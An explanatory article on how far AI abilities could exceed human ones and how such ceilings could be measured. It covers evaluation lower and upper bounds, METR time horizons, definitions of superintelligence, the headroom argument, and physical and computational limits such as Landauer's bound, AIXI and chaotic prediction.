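# How far artificial abilities can exceed human ones, and how anyone could tell

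## What a capability ceiling is, and why finding one is hard

A capability ceiling is the highest level of an ability that an agent, such as a person, a chess program or a language model, can reach. The term can refer to the limit for a single agent or for all possible agents. Researchers ask how far the best possible performance exceeds the best human performance, and whether machines could reach that limit. A more practical question is how anyone could show that a particular system can do no more than it has done so far.

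The human range on a task is the span of performance from an untrained adult to the best living human. A system is superhuman at a task if it does better than the best human. The term applies to one task at a time, so a pocket calculator is superhuman at long division even though it can't do most other things. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has none, since an attentive adult already plays it perfectly. However, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. If that is right, nobody can yet put a number on the headroom above humans in general ability, whether it is large or small.

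### Three ceilings in one example

Suppose a chess player has beaten every opponent she could find. Her results show that she is stronger than all of them, but not by how much. They would look the same whether she was slightly better than the runner-up or had never made a bad move.

Chess is a finite game, so every position has a best result that a player can force. Perfect play is therefore the ceiling for any player, human or machine. An individual player also has her own ceiling, which is the best chess she can produce under given conditions, such as two hours on the clock and no notes. It is probably well below perfect play. A test has a ceiling too. Her tournaments stop being informative around the strength of the strongest entrant, because anyone far enough above that wins every game, so the results can't be used to compare players that strong.

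These are easy to mistake for one another. If successive AI models score 60, 85, 97 and 98% on the same exam, the curve may be flattening only because the exam has too few hard questions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had this problem in early 2026. It summarises a model's ability on software tasks as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. METR then estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width of that interval to the best models having nearly saturated the test, and adds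 that the test had few very long tasks. The high end of the interval mostly reflects that shortage, though the low end is informative about the model.

Evaluators distinguish a lower bound, a level that a system demonstrably reaches, from an upper bound, a level that it demonstrably does not exceed. Each game a chess player wins gives a lower bound on her ability. A loss is weak evidence of an upper bound, since she may have been ill, short of time, or paid to lose.

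### Capability as reliable success

A system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when trying, under stated conditions of prompting, tools and computing power. Philosophers have long analysed human abilities in a similar way, as what a person would do if they tried. Each part of the definition matters for machines.

The condition about trying separates what a system does from what it could do. A language model trained to refuse requests for malicious code will score zero on a test of writing such code, but because it refused, the score doesn't show whether it could have written the code. A test can also make a model look more capable than it is. A model instructed to answer "Paris" to every question will name the capital of France correctly without using any knowledge of geography. An evaluator can apply the condition without deciding whether a program can have intentions,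 by checking whether the answers follow the task. The answer should change if the question is about Italy instead of France, but not if the question is only reworded. The check works less well for a task such as translation, where almost any change of wording changes the task.

Reliability is more contentious, and some researchers leave it out. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), a study of how training methods affect reasoning in language models, uses "accuracy" for success on a single attempt and keeps "capability" for whether a correct answer lies anywhere among the responses that a model can generate. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

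1 − (1 − p)^k

and the average of this quantity over all the problems in a test is the model's pass@k. It climbs quickly. A model with one chance in a hundred per attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500.

Which usage is more sensible depends on whether someone can pick out the success from among the failures. A mathematician with a proof-checking program can easily discard ninety-nine bad proofs, but a company that lets an agent run its payroll wants the first attempt to work. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference with two imaginary models. One solves nine tasks out of ten on all four attempts. The other solves each of the same nine on at least one attempt, but none on all four, so it can do everything the first can, but not reliably. A claim about a ceiling needs to specify which kind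 of success it concerns, because the ceiling for occasional success may be far above the ceiling for reliable success.

### From a trained model to a test score

The stated conditions, the last part of the definition, cover a great deal of engineering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "agent" for an AI that can plan, carry out tasks of many steps and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. A language-model agent consists of a trained model and a scaffold. The model is a program that has learned from a large body of data to take in text and produce text, and the scaffold is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. On a programming job, the scaffold typically starts by giving the model a description of the work. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and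 the cycle repeats until the model submits something or the budget runs out.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the many choices behind a single score. The evaluator picks a version of the model, the interface, the sampling settings (which govern how much randomness goes into the output), the tools, and a limit on text or queries. The evaluator also chooses a prompt template (which turns each task into an input), a criterion for a good answer, a metric, and usually a baseline for comparison. Changing any of these may change the score.

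Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, set out why this matters for anyone who wants to reason from a score to an ability. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for human examinees, treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus a random error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The errors average zero, so repeated testing converges on the true score. Jo and Wilson argue that current AI systems violate this assumption systematically. Their performance shifts with the phrasing of a question, with the sampling settings and with the surrounding context, and a more realistic model has a term for each:

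φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε

where x stands for the phrasing, h for the settings and c for the context. Repeating the same test a thousand times shrinks the effect of ε and leaves the other three terms where they were. An evaluator who happened to choose an unhelpful phrasing will therefore measure the wrong value with great precision.

A system's capability ceiling is its best performance under any conditions that a user or an attacker could arrange. Evaluators look for it through elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability with better prompting, tools, further training or more computing power. The best result from the conditions they try is a lower bound on the ceiling, because untried conditions can raise the maximum but never reduce it. An upper bound requires a claim about every possible condition, including prompts that nobody has written and scaffolds that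 nobody has built.

### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Terms for very high levels of AI ability are usually defined relative to human performance. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. Those models lack breadth, performing far above human level on some tasks and below it on others.

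Superintelligence, or "ASI", is a much higher standard. Genewein and colleagues define it as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually every task humans care about. The definition excludes AlphaGo, which is superhuman at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which is superhuman at predicting protein structures, because each excels in only one domain. Their imagined comparison group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. A superintelligence would reliably do better than that group, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. A system that matched human experts in every domain without surpassing them would fall between the two definitions.

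The definition specifies the year 2010 because people with textbooks, computers and AI assistants can do more than people without them, so any threshold set by "what humans can do" rises as technology improves. Without a fixed date and duration, the standard would be self-defeating, because a group of humans with enough time could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, under which a system counts as superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to the results. They set it aside, partly because that threshold might become much harder to reach if humans can keep using AI to increase their own abilities.

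Their preferred definition is clear enough to debate, but it can't be used as a test, because no one can assemble tens of thousands of experts, take away everything invented since 2010 and wait ten years. Genewein and colleagues also list measuring general intelligence beyond the human range, with any finite benchmark, as an unsolved problem, and they hold that nobody can yet reliably forecast where the capability ceiling will lie.

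### Why developers need an upper bound

In practice, the demand for an upper bound comes mostly from safety policy. Sixteen AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, and companies have since published frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must take stronger measures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives pauses in deployment and tighter information security as examples. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all work this way. A developer that wants to release a model without the stronger safeguards has to show that the model is below the threshold, which it can't do by demonstrating the model's successes, however many there are.

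Existing tests do not show a model's capability ceiling either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Several developers now report that their evaluations no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, and some report the same for cyberattacks. These reports mean that the developers no longer have evidence that the risk is lower, not that they have found that a model can help someone make a weapon. A cautious policy has to treat the two cases alike. The risk thresholds are also largely qualitative, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out, which leaves room for dispute about exactly where they lie.

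Because a model's capability ceiling is hard to find, some regulators use the amount of computation spent on training as a proxy. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Anyone with access to the training records can check that figure without testing the model, but two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ widely in what they can do.

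### The position in late 2026

On the tasks that evaluators measure best, abilities showed no sign of levelling off in late 2026. Genewein and colleagues cite two proofs that AI systems had produced by then: one of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and one showing that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original suite, and some abilities were still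 improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Earlier that month, METR had assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Its central estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and METR had observed no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which adds that much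 of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

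## Why artificial abilities could exceed the human range

The main reason to expect machines to pass the human range is that human brains developed under limits that machines don't share. A brain has to run on little energy, fit inside a skull and learn everything within one lifetime. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) sets out the headroom argument in numbered steps. The central ones are roughly these:

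1. Human brains exist, so human-level intelligence is physically possible.
2. Nobody knows of a reason to think that human brains are near the limits of possible intelligence.
3. Machines have some intrinsic advantages over brains.
4. Therefore, minds substantially more capable than human ones are very likely to be possible.

The first premise needs some care, because no single person can do every job as well as the best person at it. A brain may only have room for one career's worth of knowledge, in which case a machine that could do any job would need far more storage than a brain. AI Impacts therefore uses humanity as a whole, rather than one brain, as its proof that such abilities are possible. It also distinguishes what is possible from what anyone can build. The exact motion of the water over Niagara Falls in the last ten minutes was physically possible, since it happened, but nobody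 could reproduce it on purpose. AI Impacts sees no sign that minds are similarly hard to reproduce, partly because AI systems already do many of the things that people do.

The second premise is the most disputable, since a lack of known reasons is weak evidence. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) strengthens it by listing constraints on the brain that have nothing to do with how useful more intelligence would be. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head. Brains consume a lot of energy, neurons signal slowly and somewhat unreliably, and wiring takes up a growing share of the brain's volume as the number of neurons rises. Sotala expects extra intelligence to bring sharply smaller gains at some point, but it would be a coincidence if that point were exactly the level humans happened to evolve.

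Some evidence also suggests that the gains continue up to the top of the human range. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth followed over 5,000 exceptionally talented people for decades. Among those in the top 1% of ability, 32% of the highest quarter earned doctorates and 7.5% earned patents, compared with 20% and 3.8% of the lowest quarter. In a group selected at the one-in-10,000 level, 19% earned patents. But a patent goes to whoever reaches an invention first, so a small edge in ability could produce a large difference in results even if ability were levelling off.

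### Six advantages of digital systems

In support of the third premise, Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve. Two concern speed. A language model can take in several books in seconds, and its internal processing can also be faster. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor's clock ticks about two billion times, and light in an optical link travels about a million times faster than a nerve signal. AI Impacts takes these figures from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The figures describe components, and a language model needs billions of arithmetic operations to produce one word, so it doesn't think ten million times faster than a person. The time taken to finish a piece of work is a better guide. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI run that translated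 Bun, a codebase of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

Memory is another advantage. Today's models have memorised large parts of the internet, and Genewein and colleagues doubt that this is close to the technological limit. They also expect AI working memory, which holds whatever a mind is using at the moment, to become far larger than a person's. Sotala warns that adding memory chips to a simulated brain would not enlarge its working memory, which may depend on how well the brain filters out irrelevant information.

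An AI system can also move to a different computer, while a person has to keep the same brain. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown by about 50% a year for six decades. At that rate, an unchanged program would cost about 1/58 as much to run after ten years.

An exact copy of an AI system has everything the original learned, whereas every new surgeon has to start from the beginning. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, there could be ten billion copies of each AI system running today, more than the number of people on Earth.

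Finally, copies of a model can share experience directly. Large training runs already depend on this, with many chips processing different data and pooling the resulting adjustments to the model. But a record of someone else's decisions doesn't always contain enough information to learn how to make good ones.

Digital systems have drawbacks too. Analogue computation, which brains partly use, could in principle need less energy. Genewein and colleagues also report an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that people form deep and general ideas because they can say only a few words a second and so have to work out what matters. A machine that can transmit everything may never need to do this, and so may never learn how. Training on human writing gives models some human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether it gives them enough.

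### Faster, more numerous or cleverer

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of his chapter on them, explains which tasks suit each one. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing system, and it is best at work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't manage in practice, just as people do things that no amount of training would teach another animal. Even on a simple task, speed and numbers can help by different amounts. Someone working ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would be only slightly quicker than one.

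Fast input, output and processing contribute to speed, while copying and shared experience contribute to the collective form. The ability to change computers helps with both, because it allows upgrades and lets one system spread over many machines. Only memory bears directly on quality, and Sotala's warning applies to it. The six advantages therefore make a stronger case for faster and more numerous minds than for smarter ones. Bostrom answers that each form could eventually create the others, so all three have the same "indirect reach". A large population of fast researchers could presumably design a better mind, though that assumes the design problem can be solved with speed and numbers.

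### Headroom in human expertise

Sotala makes a more direct case for quality, arguing that machines could improve on two skills that experts have and novices lack. On this account, intelligence is the ability to predict which actions will achieve a goal. In familiar situations, experts do this by recognising patterns. For example, one fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house because a kitchen fire was too hot, too quiet and unaffected by water. The floor then collapsed into a burning basement that he hadn't known about. In unfamiliar situations, experts mentally simulate what might happen.

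The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations tend to involve only about three causal factors and six changes of state, and suspected that working memory was the reason. Computer models can have tens of thousands of variables, although it is much harder to combine different kinds of model flexibly. To estimate how much predictions might improve with better simulation, Sotala uses the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest on questions such as whether Greece would leave the EU. After the first year, its best participants, the "superforecasters", had a Brier score of 0.25, against 0.37 for the others. The Brier score measures error, and on the scale used here 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.5. The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Some of them spent only a few hours a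 day on forecasting, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others. Sotala takes this to suggest that a modest increase in what a mind can take into account may greatly improve its predictions.

The superforecasters' results are good evidence that typical forecasters can improve, but superforecasters are human, so the results don't show how far anything could exceed the best people. By the end of the second year their score was 0.07, where 0 is perfect, so even a perfect forecaster could have beaten them by only 0.07 on questions like those. A large improvement would be possible only on harder questions, such as those about events several years away.

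On pattern recognition, Sotala mainly argues that how predictable a subject is depends partly on who is predicting. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists learned from theory what to measure. Individual people's behaviour may also be more predictable than it seems to human observers. By 2015, software could judge someone's personality from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends could. Some events will remain unpredictable for any mind, but Sotala sees no reason to think that people are already close to the limit of what can be predicted.

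### From some abilities to every ability

AI Impacts defines superhuman AI as a set of systems that match people at virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them at some. So even if its argument succeeds, it doesn't show that machines could surpass people at everything. A machine could choose lunch from a menu faster or more cheaply than a person, but it couldn't choose a much better lunch. The argument also applies more clearly to some broad abilities than to others.

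The argument applies directly to speed and memorisation. Machines can already memorise more than people and are faster at most work with text and code, though their lead in speed shrinks when the work has to wait for events in the outside world. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his site The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no amount of thought will reveal how cells age without a great many experiments.

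A chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well, as Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. No individual knows as much about as many subjects, but chatbots still perform below human level on some tasks. Cheap storage explains their wide knowledge, but the headroom argument does not guarantee that their weaknesses will disappear.

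Machines are ahead of people in parts of mathematical reasoning, where they have proved results that people had not. They have written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many in a form that a computer can check. The argument applies well to this kind of reasoning, because speed and repeated attempts help wherever a computer can check whether an answer is correct.

METR's results on research design and philosophical argument suggest that people still lead in judgement. The argument that machines could exceed the human range is weaker for this ability, because experts need feedback to improve. Sotala cites a list by the psychologist James Shanteau on which weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Intelligence analysts often never learn whether they were right. A machine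 in the same job would have the same problem, though it would have a lower human standard to beat.

It is hard to tell whether a model is more persuasive than the best humans, because there is no world ranking of human persuaders to compare it with. The argument that artificial abilities could exceed the human range applies to some of the skills involved, such as predicting how an individual will react or holding millions of conversations at once. But listeners also limit how persuasive a model can be, because some people will not change their minds whatever anyone tells them.

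The argument mostly doesn't cover physical skill. Machines run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people, but Kelly observes that no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Faster processing would help a robot control its body, but it wouldn't supply better motors, batteries or skin. Genewein and colleagues leave general robotics out of their forecasts.

### Whether human data sets a cap

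Language models start out by learning to imitate human writing, but a model trained by imitation can outperform the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models to predict the next move in Lichess games, using only games by players below a certain rating. The models saw the moves and the results, but never the rules or the ratings. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, which is still ordinary amateur strength. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players in its data.

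The explanation is partly mathematical. Suppose that k players contribute equally to the data, and that R₁ to Rₖ measure the average quality of their moves. A perfect imitator reproduces each player's habits equally often, so its expected quality is

R = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. The models did better only at a low "temperature", a setting that makes a model favour its most probable output. Suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 40% of the time, and otherwise picks one of six bad moves at random. A perfect imitator will go wrong 60% of the time, while a model that always chooses the most common move will never go wrong. In effect, the players vote.

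A vote corrects mistakes only if the voters make different ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 1500 model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. Any limit on this method therefore comes from the errors the sources share, not from the ability of the best source.

Abreu and colleagues describe two further ways for an imitator to surpass its sources. The first is selection. Lawyers write more about law than other people do, so a model that learns the usual answer to a legal question learns mostly from lawyers. The second is generalisation, in which a model combines facts that no single source knew. If one person writes where a composer was born and another writes which river runs through that town, a model trained on both texts could name the river at the composer's birthplace. To study these effects, Abreu and colleagues trained a small model on facts about a fictional world, written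 by simulated experts. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly. Real experts often share misconceptions, so voting would probably help less outside the simulation.

Voting, selection and combination all rearrange what people already know. To go further, a model needs another source of information, and its own output isn't always enough. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) examines training in which a model repeatedly learns from its own answers and a fixed set of examples. Over six rounds, a small model's average score on four benchmarks rose at first, then levelled off after the third. According to the paper, this happened because the model was still learning to imitate the examples, so the examples set its upper limit.

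Training can escape that limit if something other than a human example shows whether an attempt succeeded. AlphaGo trained on human games and then played against itself, with the rules of Go determining who had won. A proof-checking program gives a similar signal in mathematics. An AI system produced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture when no human text contained one, so human data evidently doesn't limit models to what people have already proved. It may still limit them in subjects such as ethics or literary criticism, where nobody has an automatic way to tell a better answer from a worse one.

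### Whether intelligence is a single ladder

Kelly objects mainly to the phrase "smarter than humans", which he considers meaningless because intelligence is not a single dimension. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but it is very bad at most things that people find easy. Kelly expects machines to exceed people in many dimensions, but he doesn't expect any one machine to do everything better, because engineers always have to trade one strength against another. He also asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum, though in chess and Go, at least, machines have surpassed the best human players.

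*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, dated 1 April 2017) parodies this type of objection with seven mock proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, since it could refer to height, weight, volume or something more complicated, so every machine must be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. In a footnote, they concede that lamp posts exceed humans in "narrow dimensions". The joke works because a cruise ship is larger than a person on every sensible measure. One thing can exceed another on every measure even if nobody can combine the measures into a single number.

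The parody does not settle whether abilities are like sizes. Height, weight and volume usually rise together when something gets bigger, but mental abilities may be less closely linked.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue against building superintelligence, agree with Kelly that intelligence is not a single quantity and that progress can run into bottlenecks. But in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and people are still far more capable than chimpanzees. That gap didn't require enormously more hardware, since a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, as Sotala notes. The comparison is a good reason to take seriously the possibility of a large overall gap between machines and people. It doesn't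 show that machines would be better at everything, since humans came to dominate the planet without ever matching squirrels at remembering where acorns are buried.

Kelly's point about trade-offs is harder to dismiss, but it applies less to software than to brains. A brain that devotes more tissue to vision has less for everything else. A computer system can store separate specialized programs and use whichever one a task needs, so adding one that predicts protein structures doesn't make its chess program worse. The trade-off becomes the cost of storing and running more programs, and Genewein and colleagues explicitly allow a superintelligence to consist of millions of instances.

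*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defends a position close to Kelly's but does not treat it as a reason to doubt superhuman AI. It describes general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argues that reducing this ability to one number requires arbitrary choices. It predicts that AI will mix superhuman and subhuman abilities even within a single subject, where a brilliant answer may come with an error that few people would make. If so, a machine could pass people in one ability after another with no particular moment when it became smarter than them.

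## Theoretical limits on any agent

Machines can escape many of the limits on human brains, but some limits apply to any agent. An agent can do only so much computing with a given amount of energy or matter. Some mathematical problems have no general solution, and no agent can measure the world precisely enough to predict all of it. Such a limit helps in judging how far machines could exceed people only if someone also knows how close people are to it. The physical limits on computing are so far above what the brain can do that they hardly constrain anything, while some limits on prediction are only a little above what people can already do.

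### Energy and matter

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A computer erases a bit whenever it overwrites a 0 or a 1 without keeping any record of the old value, and each erasure releases heat of at least

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, this comes to about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. A computer with the same power supply could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

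Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, so it is hard to compare a brain with Landauer's limit for 20 watts. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) collects estimates that range from 10^11 to 10^43 arithmetic operations a second. One method multiplies the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, by how often neurons fire, which gives 10^12 to 10^17. If each operation erased one bit, Landauer's limit would be at least 70,000 times higher than that, and possibly billions of times higher. The real gap is probably smaller, since one arithmetic operation usually erases many bits. The 10^43 estimate comes from modelling the random motion of molecules. It is far above Landauer's limit, so it must describe the computing needed to simulate a brain on a digital computer, not the computing that the brain does.

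Landauer's bound limits efficiency more than ability. A data centre that draws a gigawatt has 50 million times the power of a brain, so it can waste most of its energy and still compute more. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid the bound.

Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, calculated a more extreme limit in 2000. Quantum mechanics restricts how quickly any system can change from one distinguishable state to another. A system with energy E can make at most 2E/(πħ) such changes a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules (E = mc²), which allows about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. A computer that reached this limit would have to convert all its mass into energy, and Lloyd compared it to a thermonuclear explosion. A brain weighs a little over a kilogram, and Lloyd's limit for one kilogram is more than 10^33 times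 the highest synapse-based estimate.

Physics therefore allows far more raw computation than the brain performs, but we can infer very little from this about what anyone could do with it. Genewein and colleagues also list the speed of light and the maximum density of information as limits, but concede that such limits don't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. More ordinary limits, such as the time experiments take, are likely to matter sooner.

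### Problems that no program can solve

Some problems have no general solution, however fast the computer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write a program that runs H on its own code, then runs for ever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run for ever. H would be wrong about that program, so H can't exist.

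Turing's theorem gives people no advantage over machines, because nobody has shown that people can solve the halting problem either. It also doesn't rule out solving individual cases. For example, a program could go through the even numbers above 2 and stop when it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and the theorem doesn't prevent a person or a machine from proving or refuting that conjecture.

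Other problems have solutions that seem to take too long to find. Suppose a planner has to make n yes-or-no choices and can find the best plan only by trying every combination. There are 2^n combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second can handle about 55 choices in a year. A kilogram of matter at Lloyd's limit, checking one combination per operation, would be more than 10^41 times faster but could handle only about 193 choices in the same time.

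However, trying every combination is rarely the only option. Computer scientists usually measure a problem's difficulty by its worst case, and typical cases may be much easier. No known method is fast in every case of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, but in 2006 a program called Concorde found the shortest route through 85,900 points and proved that no route was shorter. Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate solutions often work well with far less computing than the worst case requires. For a delivery company, a route 1% longer than the best one would be good enough.

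Many of the supposed limits are also conjectures. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many other results assume, states that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI systems have already produced candidate refutations of it. Complexity theory therefore gives no usable estimate of how far any agent could exceed people at a practical task such as designing a drug.

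### The Legg-Hutter measure and AIXI

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence that comes with its own maximum. They give each agent π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. An environment includes a task, because it rewards some actions more than others. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

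Suppose only two environments existed, one with K = 3 and a weight of 1/8, the other with K = 5 and a weight of 1/32. Agent A expects a reward of 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the other, so it scores about 0.119. Agent B expects 0.5 and 1.0, so it scores about 0.094. Agent A counts as more intelligent even though B has the higher unweighted average.

AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter devised, has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, with an initial probability proportional to 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it lowers the probability of the environments that predicted something else, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all environments. Since AIXI weights environments in the same way as the score does, maximising its expected reward also maximises its score. It needs no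 special rule for exploring, because it tries unfamiliar actions whenever what it expects to learn is worth more than the reward it gives up. Other agents can do better in particular environments, though not on the weighted average. A chess program, for example, would beat AIXI in their first few games, while AIXI was still learning the rules.

Nobody can run AIXI, partly because of the halting problem. To find K(μ), a computer would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify them all. Computable programs can approximate AIXI more closely with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily.

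The Legg-Hutter score isn't computable either, so nobody knows a typical person's score or how far it is from the maximum. Even the ranking of two agents can depend on the arbitrary choice of programming language used to measure program length. Changing the language can add the length of an interpreter, a program that translates between the two languages. An interpreter only 20 bits long could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

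It is also unclear what AIXI implies about systems such as language models. AIXI is a way of learning, so a fair comparison would give it the model's training data before testing either. Even then, a more specialised method might do better on a particular benchmark. Genewein and colleagues liken the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell anyone how to build a modern engine. But thermodynamics gives engineers a maximum efficiency to compare with a real engine's, and AIXI offers nothing comparable for a real AI system.

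### Pinball and the limits of prediction

For some tasks, researchers can calculate both the ceiling on performance and the distance to it. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts does this for a simplified version of pinball. A ball rolls without friction among three discs, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from its neighbours. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible, which requires predicting its path.

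Suppose that the ball's real path is a small distance d to one side of the path that the player expects. The discs are curved, so the two paths meet the surface at slightly different angles. If R is the radius of the disc, and θ is the angle between the ball's path and a line from the disc's centre to the point of impact, the surface angle differs by d/(R cos θ). The bounce doubles this difference, and the paths then spread apart as they cross the distance L to the next disc. By that point the error is

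d′ = 2Ld / (R cos θ)

Since cos θ is at most 1, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, which is 5 for these discs. After N bounces, the error is at least 5^N times its initial size.

Each bounce multiplies the error by five, so if a player knows the ball's position to the nearest millimetre, the error will be 2.5 cm after two bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball aimed at the middle of the next disc could miss it. With an initial error of 10^-10 metres, about the size of an atom, a player could follow the ball for about 12 bounces, since 5^12 × 10^-10 metres is 2.4 cm. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from following it much further, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

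The best possible player could follow the ball for about six times as many bounces as someone with millimetre precision, and no agent could do much better than that. Ten extra bounces require ten million times the precision. Extra intelligence would help only by producing better instruments, because the geometry is already easy.

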